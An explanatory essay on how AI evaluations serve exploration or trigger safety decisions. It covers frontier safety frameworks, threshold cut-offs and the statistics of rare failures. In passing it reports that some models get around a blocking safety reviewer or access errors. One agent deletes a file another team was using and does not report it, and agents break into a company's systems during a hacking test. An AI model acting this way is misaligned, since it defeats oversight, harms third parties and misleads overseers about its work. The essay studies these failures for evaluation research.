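# Exploratory evaluations of AI models, evaluations that trigger decisions, and the cost of mixing them

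## What evaluations of AI models are and how companies act on them

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do or tends to do. It may be a few hundred exam questions, vulnerable software that the model has to break into on a sealed-off computer, or a simulated office where testers watch what the model does when the system denies it access to a file. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests.

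Companies evaluate AI models for two purposes. In an exploratory evaluation, testers want to learn what a model does and why, and nobody has decided in advance that a particular result will change what the developer may do. In a decision-triggering evaluation, a company or regulator has stated in advance that a certain result will change what the developer may train, release or leave without safeguards. Both kinds can use the same questions. A company that confuses them may release a dangerous model on weak evidence or hold back a harmless one.

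### Capability, propensity and elicitation

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do at its best, and propensity evaluations measure what it tends to do when it has more than one option. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published when the model was released in September 2026, contains both. For a capability test called TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates planted errors in 52 laboratory protocols they had used themselves, and the model had to find and fix them. One of the propensity tests placed the model in the middle of an office task, just after a second model acting as a safety reviewer had blocked one of its commands. The model could stop, look for a safer route, send nearly the same command again, or exploit a badly configured reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, took one of the last two options in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while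 Astra never took either. The score depends little on skill, because any model of this class can resend a command.

A clean record in one propensity test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. When the obstacle was an access error or a content restriction instead of a reviewer, Astra still looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, and Sol did in 64%.

A low score on a capability test may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. Trying to bring it out is called elicitation, and can involve better prompts, software tools, more computing time or further training. OpenAI describes its own capability results as a lower bound, since someone with a better method might get more from the same model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that the company has to test conservatively because other people may put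 far more effort into eliciting a dangerous ability than the company put into assessing it.

Safety training makes elicitation harder still. OpenAI trains its models to refuse many questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer in the raw score. On a 60-question test of the unwritten know-how involved in making a biological weapon, Astra scored 63%, or 90% once OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. OpenAI takes a score of 80% as a sign of dangerous ability, so Astra reached the threshold only after the adjustment. OpenAI goes by the adjusted score, which errs towards overstating the danger. For its tests of the most advanced biological abilities, it also uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the training to refuse.

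### From a dangerous ability to a score

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, described in a company's safety policy, at which new safeguards are required. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which includes an example from OpenAI. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry when it can give "novice" actors, people with only a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats.

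Nobody can test that claim directly, because doing so would mean giving a novice the model and seeing whether they made a weapon. OpenAI instead assumes that a main obstacle for novices is laboratory skill, especially the kind people learn only through hands-on work. It chooses tests of that skill and sets a cut-off for each one based on how human experts perform.

| Test | Cut-off | Origin of the cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
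|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | Roughly the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended (108 questions) | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with doctorates | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | The experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with doctorates | 48.4% | 63.5% |

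Astra passed three of the four cut-offs, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High as a precaution. These results are weaker evidence than the count suggests, because OpenAI suspects that two of the tests are at or near saturation, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. It is considering retiring both. It also says that studies with people working in real laboratories may change the conclusion. The decision also depends on the assumption that a novice's main obstacle is a lack of laboratory skill. If the main obstacle is something else, such as obtaining materials, high scores on these tests are poor evidence that a model has reached the threshold.

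*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls this way of reasoning a bottleneck assessment and describes two alternatives. The less demanding one compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can infer that it is safe too. The more demanding one simulates the threat by having novices carry out a stand-in for the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and measuring how much the model raises their success rate. Testers who run a simulation don't have to guess where the obstacle lies, but they need far more people and time than they would for a set of questions.

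### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards and decisions. Companies began publishing them in September 2023. Of the twelve that METR found by December 2025, nine set capability thresholds and eight included conditions for halting development. The frameworks started as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

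OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas, the company must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. If a model reaches the upper level, "Critical", the company must have them in place during development.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. The company runs "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level, with thresholds meant to trigger an alert before the model reaches that level. Once a model has reached it, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model.

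Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It too lists capability thresholds, but since a rewrite in February the company has said little in advance about which tests would show that a model has crossed one. Test results go into a written argument about risk, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer base their decisions on that argument.

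In all three of these frameworks, someone considers the score alongside other evidence and makes a judgement. METR points out that xAI and Magic, two smaller developers, put more weight on numerical benchmarks.

### One model from training to release

Astra's path to release in the summer of 2026 is an example. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, based on recent internal tests and expert assessments. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only the goal.

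Safeguards for a Critical model are required during development, so OpenAI had to act well before release. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began automatically monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI took these steps because it had lost its rule-out, a result strong enough to conclude that a model is below a threshold. It had not yet shown that Astra was above the threshold.

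The tests were only part of the reason for the slowdown that followed. That summer, OpenAI agents working through a hacking evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for the slowdown, which included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts). The company also said it would revise its framework.

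Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI was cautious about the score because Astra's training data probably included some of those flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one by its catalogue number, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did far better than Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

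OpenAI's security experts then had the model attack real software, supervising it without giving hints. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. In tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, while Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

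In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that the model meets the Critical threshold. Unlike in biology, it gave no cut-off for this judgement, and Irregular's result shows that the evidence was mixed. OpenAI chose the more cautious conclusion, which would waste time and money if it were wrong.

OpenAI released Astra two days later. Its Safety Advisory Group had drawn on an internal report about the safeguards to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Propensity tests could also affect decisions. Before OpenAI made Astra widely available to its own staff as a coding agent, the model had to go through alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and a bad result could block that use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced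 that four outside groups, including METR, were starting independent assessments of the company's models, covering their alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

### System cards and risk reports

A system card is the document in which a company reports a new model's tests and safeguards, usually on the day of release. Astra's card includes both exploratory tests and tests that trigger decisions. It sets cut-offs for the biology results and states a consequence for crossing them. No safeguard depends on the health advice scores, which the card compares with those of earlier models. Companies can revise a card after publishing it, as OpenAI did on 22 September when it corrected Astra's health scores after finding that it had misconfigured the test.

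A risk report is a document that a developer publishes periodically to argue how much danger its models pose and why. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model to release. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has deployed publicly and some that it uses only internally. For each threat, Anthropic must set out the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether, overall, the benefits justify the risks. Outside review is required when a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions.

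Anthropic moved towards this format because it had trouble ruling out that a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but conceded that confidence on this point was getting harder to reach and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

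Researchers in other fields made a similar distinction decades ago. In 1967 the philosopher Michael Scriven separated formative evaluation, which helps people improve a teaching programme while they are developing it, from summative evaluation, which helps them decide whether to adopt it. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had argued in 1956 that a significance test loses its usual meaning in exploratory research, where the investigator chooses the hypothesis after looking at the data. The statistician John Tukey likened exploratory data analysis to detective work and confirmatory analysis to a court's judgement. In drug development, the pharmacologist Lewis Sheiner distinguished in 1997 between "learning" trials, which show how a drug's effects vary with dose and patient, and "confirming" trials, which establish whether it works.

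## What separates an exploratory evaluation from one that triggers a decision

An evaluation triggers a decision only if someone with authority over training, deployment or safeguards has specified, before the test, which result will lead to a change and what that change will be. Otherwise the evaluation is exploratory, and its findings don't change what the company may do until someone makes a new decision.

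Neither definition depends on the test's content, so a study in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help can be either kind. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may run such studies outside the schedule their safety frameworks require, to check whether the obstacles they have assumed are the real ones. A study run for that reason is exploratory. The same study triggers a decision if the developer runs it on a model it is about to release and has promised to add safeguards if the novices' success rate doubles.

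Anthropic loosened the link between its tests and its rules when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The old policy required the company to determine whether each model needed a particular level of protection, so Anthropic described tests as able to "rule in" or "rule out" a threshold. The new policy dropped that requirement. The April system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview put less emphasis on both terms and more on an overall judgement of risk, though Anthropic still used expert attackers, trials with human participants and automated tests of knowledge and skill.

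The content of a test limits its uses. An expert who spends days probing a model produces a description of what the model did, and it is hard to set a cut-off on a description. Timing matters too, because a regulator may later base a decision on an exploratory result that was produced when no decision depended on it. The testers had no cut-off to respect and may have changed the questions halfway through.

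### The parts of a decision-triggering evaluation

An evaluation that triggers a decision is complete when it has six parts: a capability threshold stated in words, a proxy task, a cut-off, a safety margin, an action and a person who decides. OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge had all six when the company applied it to GPT-6 Astra.

The threshold was OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry, which depends on whether a model's help to novices is "meaningful". Words like that are open to dispute. Anthropic's threshold covers models that can "significantly help" teams with expert backing to make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. In the Mythos system card, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading many models already meet this threshold, because they make such teams more productive in general. The company interprets the threshold as closer to constant access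 to a world-leading expert. It judged that Mythos falls short of that and expects to revise the wording.

A proxy task replaces the words with something testers can run, which in OpenAI's case is a set of 60 questions. The 80% cut-off then divides the possible scores in two. The Frontier Model Forum points out that basing a cut-off on the performance of human experts assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only when a novice using the model approaches expert level.

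A safety margin allows for the possibility that a developer has underestimated the model. Outsiders often find better ways to prompt a model in the months after its release, so the Forum suggests leaving room for improved elicitation or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. OpenAI built its margin into the scoring by counting Astra's refusals as correct answers.

The action was to have sufficient safeguards in place before deployment. Someone then has to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, and at OpenAI that is the company's leadership. The Forum describes developers separating the people who run the tests from those who decide, so that the testers face less pressure to ship. The decision-makers need enough authority to stop a release, and they formally accept the remaining risk. If responsibility is spread across several teams, a model can cross the cut-off without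 anyone acting on it.

An exploratory evaluation needs only the task. OpenAI's tests of Astra's health advice, for example, have questions and scores but no cut-off or action.

Many evaluations have only some of the parts of one that triggers a decision. Anthropic's current policy has few cut-offs, so the company's overall assessment triggers a decision, but no single test does. Each test is therefore exploratory by the definition, even though everyone who runs it knows which way a high score will shift the overall assessment.

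### Ngo's warning and the case for a science of evaluations

In 2024, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave an early argument for separating the purposes of evaluations. He worried that people were building safety evaluations because they felt something had to be done and evaluations were something they could do. He judged proposals by four criteria and often saw ones that failed all four.

Ngo's first criterion was scientific rigor. Researchers can study some properties of a model in a laboratory, but its effect on the economy depends on how society uses it, so tests of the model alone will predict this effect badly. He also wanted evaluations to be simple, so that onlookers could see that the designers hadn't arranged the result, because every arbitrary choice in a test gives its designers another chance to get the answer they hoped for.

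Ngo also preferred measurements that could track improvement over orders of magnitude. A test with a single pass mark is informative only during the short period when models are close to passing it.

An evaluation should also focus on abilities that clearly worry people, such as hacking and deception. Automated AI research didn't qualify, in his view, because it alarms only those who already believe AI could cause a catastrophe. Companies evaluated it anyway, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now have a threshold for it.

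Finally, an evaluation should motivate a useful response. Ngo wrote that safety evaluations are for creating "Schelling points", where people can expect one another to act without negotiating each time. He thought that if nobody knows what a result should lead to, working that out is often a better use of time than building the test.

A signal across scales suits exploration, while a decision trigger needs an agreed point at which to act. One measurement can provide both, but only if someone picks that point on the scale and gets others to accept it. Ngo drew a different distinction, advising designers to aim either at generating insight or at being persuasive, because "optimizing for both at once seems like a good way to get neither".

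Generating insight is close to what exploratory evaluations are for, but persuading people isn't the same as triggering a decision. A model that breaks into a bank's computers in front of legislators may persuade them to act even if no rule is in place. Ngo expected demonstrations, model releases and "warning shots" to drive action much better than evaluations would (warning shots are accidents that alarm people without being catastrophic). When a cut-off score triggers a decision, most of the persuading happens beforehand, when people accept the rule. When the result arrives, they still need to believe the score, but nobody has to convince them that it matters.

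Ngo presented these as concerns and gave no evidence that combining aims fails. His warning is probably too strong, since researchers have learned from METR's measure of the length of tasks AI models can complete, and it has also changed many people's minds.

Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) presents exploration as a stage that a field outgrows. It compares evaluations to aviation. Early in the twentieth century, pioneers were mainly trying to get planes to fly reliably. Between about 1920 and 1950, governments and companies began to agree on basic standards. After about 1960, statistical analysis increasingly supported those standards, and regulators enforced them. Apollo calls a field "ready for law" at this last stage, when people agree on the techniques and the consequences of any particular result are well defined. A field has to reach that stage before its tests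 can trigger decisions that would survive a challenge in court.

In January 2024, Apollo thought evaluations were far from reliable enough for high-stakes decisions. It cited research in which small changes to the formatting of a prompt moved the accuracy of some openly available models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had reported a change of about 5 points from details such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A). In an exploratory evaluation, testers can note such a swing and look into it, but in one that triggers a decision, a swing near the cut-off can reverse the verdict. Before anyone relied on a test for a high-stakes decision, Apollo wanted testers to know exactly what it measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, and whether running it again gives the same result. Ideally, they could also give a statistical guarantee, for example that a bad outcome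 happens less than once in 10,000 normal uses.

Ngo's advice and Apollo's are compatible, because a field can mature while each test in it keeps a single purpose. But later events have fit Apollo's account less well, because AI tests stop working as models improve, whereas a test of metal fatigue still works when planes get faster. Anthropic reported that Mythos had saturated many of its most concrete and objectively scored evaluations, which left the company with noisy trends and its own staff's impressions. It now relies more on judgement than it did two years earlier.

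In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) called the science of whether people might lose control of AI "nascent", the same word Apollo had used for the whole field. She wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or refute. Biology evaluations are further along, since testers can at least compare a model with experts on the same questions.

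### Benchmarks, red-teaming and audits

A benchmark is a standardised test whose scores people can compare across models and over time. Developers can use one to explore a model's abilities or to make a decision about it. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers following benchmark scores during training to spot unexpected jumps in ability, which is an exploratory use. Developers also use benchmarks to decide that a weaker model can skip the more demanding assessments.

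In red-teaming, experts act as attackers or try to misuse a model. It suits exploration because red-teamers can follow up whatever surprises them. Companies also use it to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic asked experts to compare Mythos with human specialists and other sources of varying quality, and relied partly on their answers when it concluded that the model was below the threshold for new biological weapons.

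Auditors examine an organisation more than a model. They check whether its claims are true and whether it has followed its own rules. An auditor could find out whether OpenAI ran the tacit knowledge test as promised, and added the safeguards, without querying Astra. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists its reviews of developers' risk assessments separately from its reports on models. METR also says it evaluates models partly to understand their abilities and partly to try out arrangements for outside evaluators, so one test can have both purposes.

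An auditor also needs a standard to check against, which is why Cotra thinks much of the talk about "auditing" AI companies is premature. The existing standards are mostly about the evaluators. One of them, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy. As a result, Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, has an *Independence and Transparency Policy*, in which it promises to disclose whether a developer paid for an evaluation. It requires the developer to do the same, including when the developer uses the results to meet internal or regulatory requirements. These disclosures help readers judge an evaluator's independence, but the policy doesn't specify what score should stop a release. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their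 work with outside evaluators while questions persist about both the science and the evaluators' independence.

### Hard cases

METR built its time-horizon measure to track a trend. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software and research, and have AI models attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the best models of early 2025 at around 50 minutes and found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper also noted that many developers had promised to base their safeguards on measured abilities, so METR had decisions in mind from the start.

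By November 2025, METR was using the measure to help assess the risk from a particular model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It called the model a "low-risk incremental improvement" with respect to two risks, that it could automate AI research and that it could survive and copy itself outside human control. METR's reasons included the model's estimated time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and the absence of risk-critical changes in how OpenAI had built and trained it.

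Two months later, in a note published by METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors warned against reading too much into a single model's figure and said the slope of the trend was what mattered. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At one doubling every six to seven months, that interval spans roughly two years of progress.

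In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut moves a model by about two months on the trend line. But if a regulator had required safeguards for models with time horizons of four and a half hours or more, the same cut would have lowered a model from five hours to four and exempted it from the requirement.

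The time horizon is still exploratory under the definition, because METR weighed it alongside other evidence. It would become decision-triggering if someone specified a length and what would happen when a model reached it. People may act on it even without such a rule. A critic complains in *How to game the METR plot* that "14 prompts ruled AI discourse in 2025", and that people in AI safety make huge changes to their forecasts and research priorities because of the plot. The critic also suspects that it has influenced large investments, but admits to not knowing what happens in boardrooms.

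Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of a finding from testing, although no rule required it to. The model had discovered and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, for use in cyber defence. According to a footnote in the system card, this decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed risks from chemical and biological weapons, automated research and misaligned models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls the model the first since GPT-2 that its developer at first kept from the public entirely. OpenAI had held GPT-2 back out of general caution, without knowing what harm it might do.

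The Mythos tests were exploratory, even though they had a larger effect than most cut-offs, because Anthropic chose to hold the model back when its policy would have allowed a release. A company under more commercial pressure might have released it. The case is also a reason to do exploratory work, since a company that ran only the tests its policy required might never have looked for these flaws.

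The security company Gray Swan has no power over the developers whose models it ranks. It publishes results from 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Across 25 scenarios, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

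The ranking is exploratory for Gray Swan, because Gray Swan can't make a developer act on a bad score. But a developer can still lose customers over a bad score, which gives it a reason to train for the test. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to keep them out of training data, which matters just as much for a test with a formal cut-off.

A customer can also turn the ranking into a trigger. Suppose a bank decides not to use any agent that cheats in more than 5% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 would qualify at 4.1%, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so the bank couldn't be sure the true rate was below its limit. The benchmark would be exploratory for Gray Swan but would trigger a decision for the bank, so only the bank would need to know whether the true rate was above 5%.

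### What each use requires

The two uses call for different levels of rigor, precommitment, resistance to gaming and disclosure.

| Requirement | Exploratory evaluation | Decision-triggering evaluation | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigor | Enough to show what is worth testing next | Enough to keep the chance of a wrong verdict acceptably low | A false lead wastes an experiment, while a wrong verdict can release a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one |
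| Precommitment | Little, since testers change the test as they learn | Test, cut-off and action fixed before the result | Explorers need to follow surprises, but a company that can move the cut-off afterwards can reach any verdict it likes |
| Resistance to gaming | Moderate, and higher if the scores are public | High, with questions that neither the model nor its trainers have seen | A cut-off gives the developer, and possibly the model, a reason to aim for one side of it |
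| Disclosure | Methods, examples and failures, as far as is safe | The rule, the result and the action, with the questions kept secret | Other researchers need details to build on a finding, while outsiders need to check that the company followed its rule |

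## How much statistical rigor each kind needs

If a bank rejects any agent that cheats in more than 5% of runs, it needs a precise estimate of how often an agent cheats. Researchers who want to understand cheating can learn a lot from two cases in 100 runs, because they can read the transcripts to see what led up to each one.

### One failure, or none

A single failure proves that a model can fail, but clean runs can only put an upper bound on how often it does. If a model fails in a fraction r of cases, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − r)^n, provided the runs are independent. The 95% upper bound on r is the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − r)^n = 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

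If a model completes 300 runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. A model that failed 1% of the time would have only a 4.9% chance of doing this. The guarantee that Apollo Research hoped for, less than one bad outcome in 10,000 uses, takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, and testers need about 47,000 runs for the same guarantee. Rates this low still matter for a popular product, since an agent that does a million tasks a day and fails once in 10,000 will fail about 100 times a day.

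Exploratory evaluations can be far less statistically rigorous than ones that trigger decisions. If a behaviour occurs in 5% of runs, 60 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one example. For rarer behaviours, building situations that provoke them is usually quicker than running more ordinary ones, but this doesn't show how often they happen in ordinary use.

### What the runs have to resemble

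The rule of three assumes that the test cases resemble the cases in which people will use the model. GPT-6 Astra had a clean record with the reviewer that blocked its command, but thousands more runs would have tightened the bound for that situation without revealing that the model sometimes looked for ways around other obstacles. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) points out the same limit in machine learning generally. Researchers usually keep back part of their data for a final test, which estimates how a model will do on more examples from the same source but not on examples from a different one.

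Repeated runs of one task also provide less evidence than runs of different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failure depended entirely on the task, 300 runs without a failure, six on each of 50 tasks, would count as only 50 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 6%, rather than the 1% calculated by treating all 300 runs as independent.

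High test scores don't guarantee good work outside the tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's own capabilities index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths estimated from benchmarks with companies' internal data. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times the lengths in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam had to convert scores on Epoch's index into task lengths. The finding that benchmarks overstate what models can do is more believable, since METR also finds that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks it.

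When an evaluation is used to rule out a dangerous capability, it is fairly harmless for the test to be tidier than the real task, because a model that can't do the tidy version probably can't do the messy one either. The difference matters more when a company wants to rely on a model, for instance to monitor other models, because the model may score well on the test but do the real work poorly.

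### How sure a decision-maker has to be

A developer deciding whether to add safeguards can make two mistakes. A false alarm means adding them to a harmless model, at a cost F in money, delay and lost usefulness. A miss means leaving a dangerous model without them, at a cost M. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing without them has an expected cost of p × M. The developer should therefore add them when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

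p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm, the developer should apply safeguards once the probability of danger passes 1%. This assumes that the safeguards prevent all the harm. If they prevent only half of it, the threshold rises to about 2%.

Turning a bound on a failure rate into a probability of danger requires a starting estimate of that probability. Suppose a developer thinks before testing that there is a 10% chance the model is dangerous, that a dangerous model would fail in 1% of runs, and that a harmless one would never fail. After 100 clean runs, the probability of danger drops to 3.9%. Someone deciding only whether the worry deserves another month of research has learned a good deal. But a developer who considers missing a dangerous model 99 times worse than adding unnecessary safeguards should add them unless the probability is below 1%, which would take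 239 clean runs.

| How bad a miss is, compared with a false alarm | Add safeguards if the probability of danger exceeds | Clean runs needed to go without them |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | None |
| 99 times worse | 1% | 239 |
| 999 times worse | 0.1% | 469 |
| 9,999 times worse | 0.01% | 698 |

People disagree enormously about how bad a miss would be, but in this example each tenfold increase in the harm from a miss adds only about 230 runs. The failure rate that testers need to detect matters much more. If a dangerous model failed in only 1 run in 10,000, the developer in the second row would need about 24,000 clean runs.

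More runs can't reveal failures that occur only in conditions the test leaves out. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model would pass every run because the test omits the conditions in which it fails. Even after an unlimited number of clean runs, the probability of danger would be 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.9), or about 2.2%. A developer with a decision point of 1% could never go without safeguards based on this test, and would do better to spend the money on a different one.

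Nobody can measure F and M precisely, so the formula is useful mainly for making a policy's assumptions about them explicit. When OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as correct answers, it accepted a higher risk of a false alarm to lower the risk of a miss, which makes sense only if it thinks a miss is worse. Either error does less harm when a researcher is choosing what to study next. If wasting a week and overlooking a discovery are about equally bad, even odds that a finding is real are enough to justify pursuing it.

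### Many tests and movable cut-offs

Testers usually run several versions of a test, with different prompts, scoring rules and sets of tasks. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm on each of 20 independent variants, it has a 64% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.95^20). Likewise, if a dangerous model has a 5% chance of scoring below the cut-off on each variant, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once, and a developer hoping for a pass can choose to report that result.

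An explorer can take the variants that raised an alarm and rerun them on new questions, where a false alarm has only a 5% chance of recurring. A decision-maker has to know how many variants were tested, because the standard correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by that number. With 20 variants, each may give a false alarm only 0.25% of the time, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. The correction also makes real danger easier to miss, so when a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm, it may be better to accept the false alarms and investigate each one.

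When METR moved its tests to new software, it compared the old and new results for each of 170 tasks and found a statistically significant difference in three (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, we would expect eight or nine such differences by chance alone, so these three are no reason to suspect those tasks.

Bell and Kampman (2021) warn in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* that a large enough search will almost certainly produce false positives. They describe machine learning researchers trying various ideas against a benchmark and publishing only the most promising. In a survey they cite of more than 2,000 psychologists, 67% admitted to similar selective reporting.

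Choosing a cut-off after seeing the scores is another kind of search. Suppose five of ten older models are known from expensive studies to be dangerous, and a test's scores have nothing to do with danger. A cut-off fixed beforehand will sort five of the ten correctly on average. If the testers look at the scores first and pick whichever cut-off sorts the models best, they will sort 6.5 correctly on average, and at least seven 48% of the time, so the worthless test will look informative. On the next ten models, the chosen cut-off will sort only five correctly on average.

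The choice of what to count can matter even more. Hofman and colleagues give an example in which researchers predicted how widely social media posts would spread. Predictions of whether a post would get at least ten re-posts were close to 100% accurate. Few posts get that many, so always guessing "no" would nearly always be right. With the same data and the same kind of model, predictions of the number of re-posts explained about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both might in good faith prefer the version with the better result, so Hofman and colleagues want researchers to preregister their choices, meaning to declare them in advance.

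### Using the same questions again

A search can also stretch over months. A developer tests a model, changes its training, tests it again on the same questions, and keeps whatever raised the score. Each choice depends on earlier results, so the developer can't list the variants at the start and correct for their number. Over time, the score comes to reflect quirks of those questions, which is called overfitting.

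*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how large the effect can be, using data with no pattern. The data had 20,000 examples, each a list of 10,000 random numbers with a random label of +1 or −1. Half the examples formed a training set, and the other half formed a holdout set, which analysts keep back to check their conclusions. Because the labels were random, no method can be expected to predict more than 50% of them correctly. A simulated analyst looked for positions in the list where the numbers correlated with the label in the training set, kept those with a similar correlation in the holdout set, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier was right on more than 63% of the holdout set but only about 50% of fresh data.

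The 13 extra points arise because the analyst mistakenly used the holdout set twice, first to choose the positions and then to grade the result. About 500 of the 10,000 positions pass the analyst's check by luck. In the holdout set, the numbers at these positions are shifted towards the right label by about 0.015 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Over 500 positions, the shifts add up to about 7.6, while the random scatter of the sum is about 22, the square root of 500. A shift one-third the size of the scatter puts the sum on the right side 63% of the time.

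Dwork and colleagues' solution is an algorithm called Thresholdout. Analysts can study the training set however they like but can query the holdout set only through the algorithm. For each query, it compares the results on the two sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised margin, about 4 percentage points in the experiment, the algorithm returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with some random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. Because analysts learn so little about the holdout set, they can't fit their choices to its quirks.

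With Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted the holdout set and got a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 positions carried a weak but real signal, and the analyst still built a good classifier from them. The method can support a very large number of queries as long as few of them draw on the budget.

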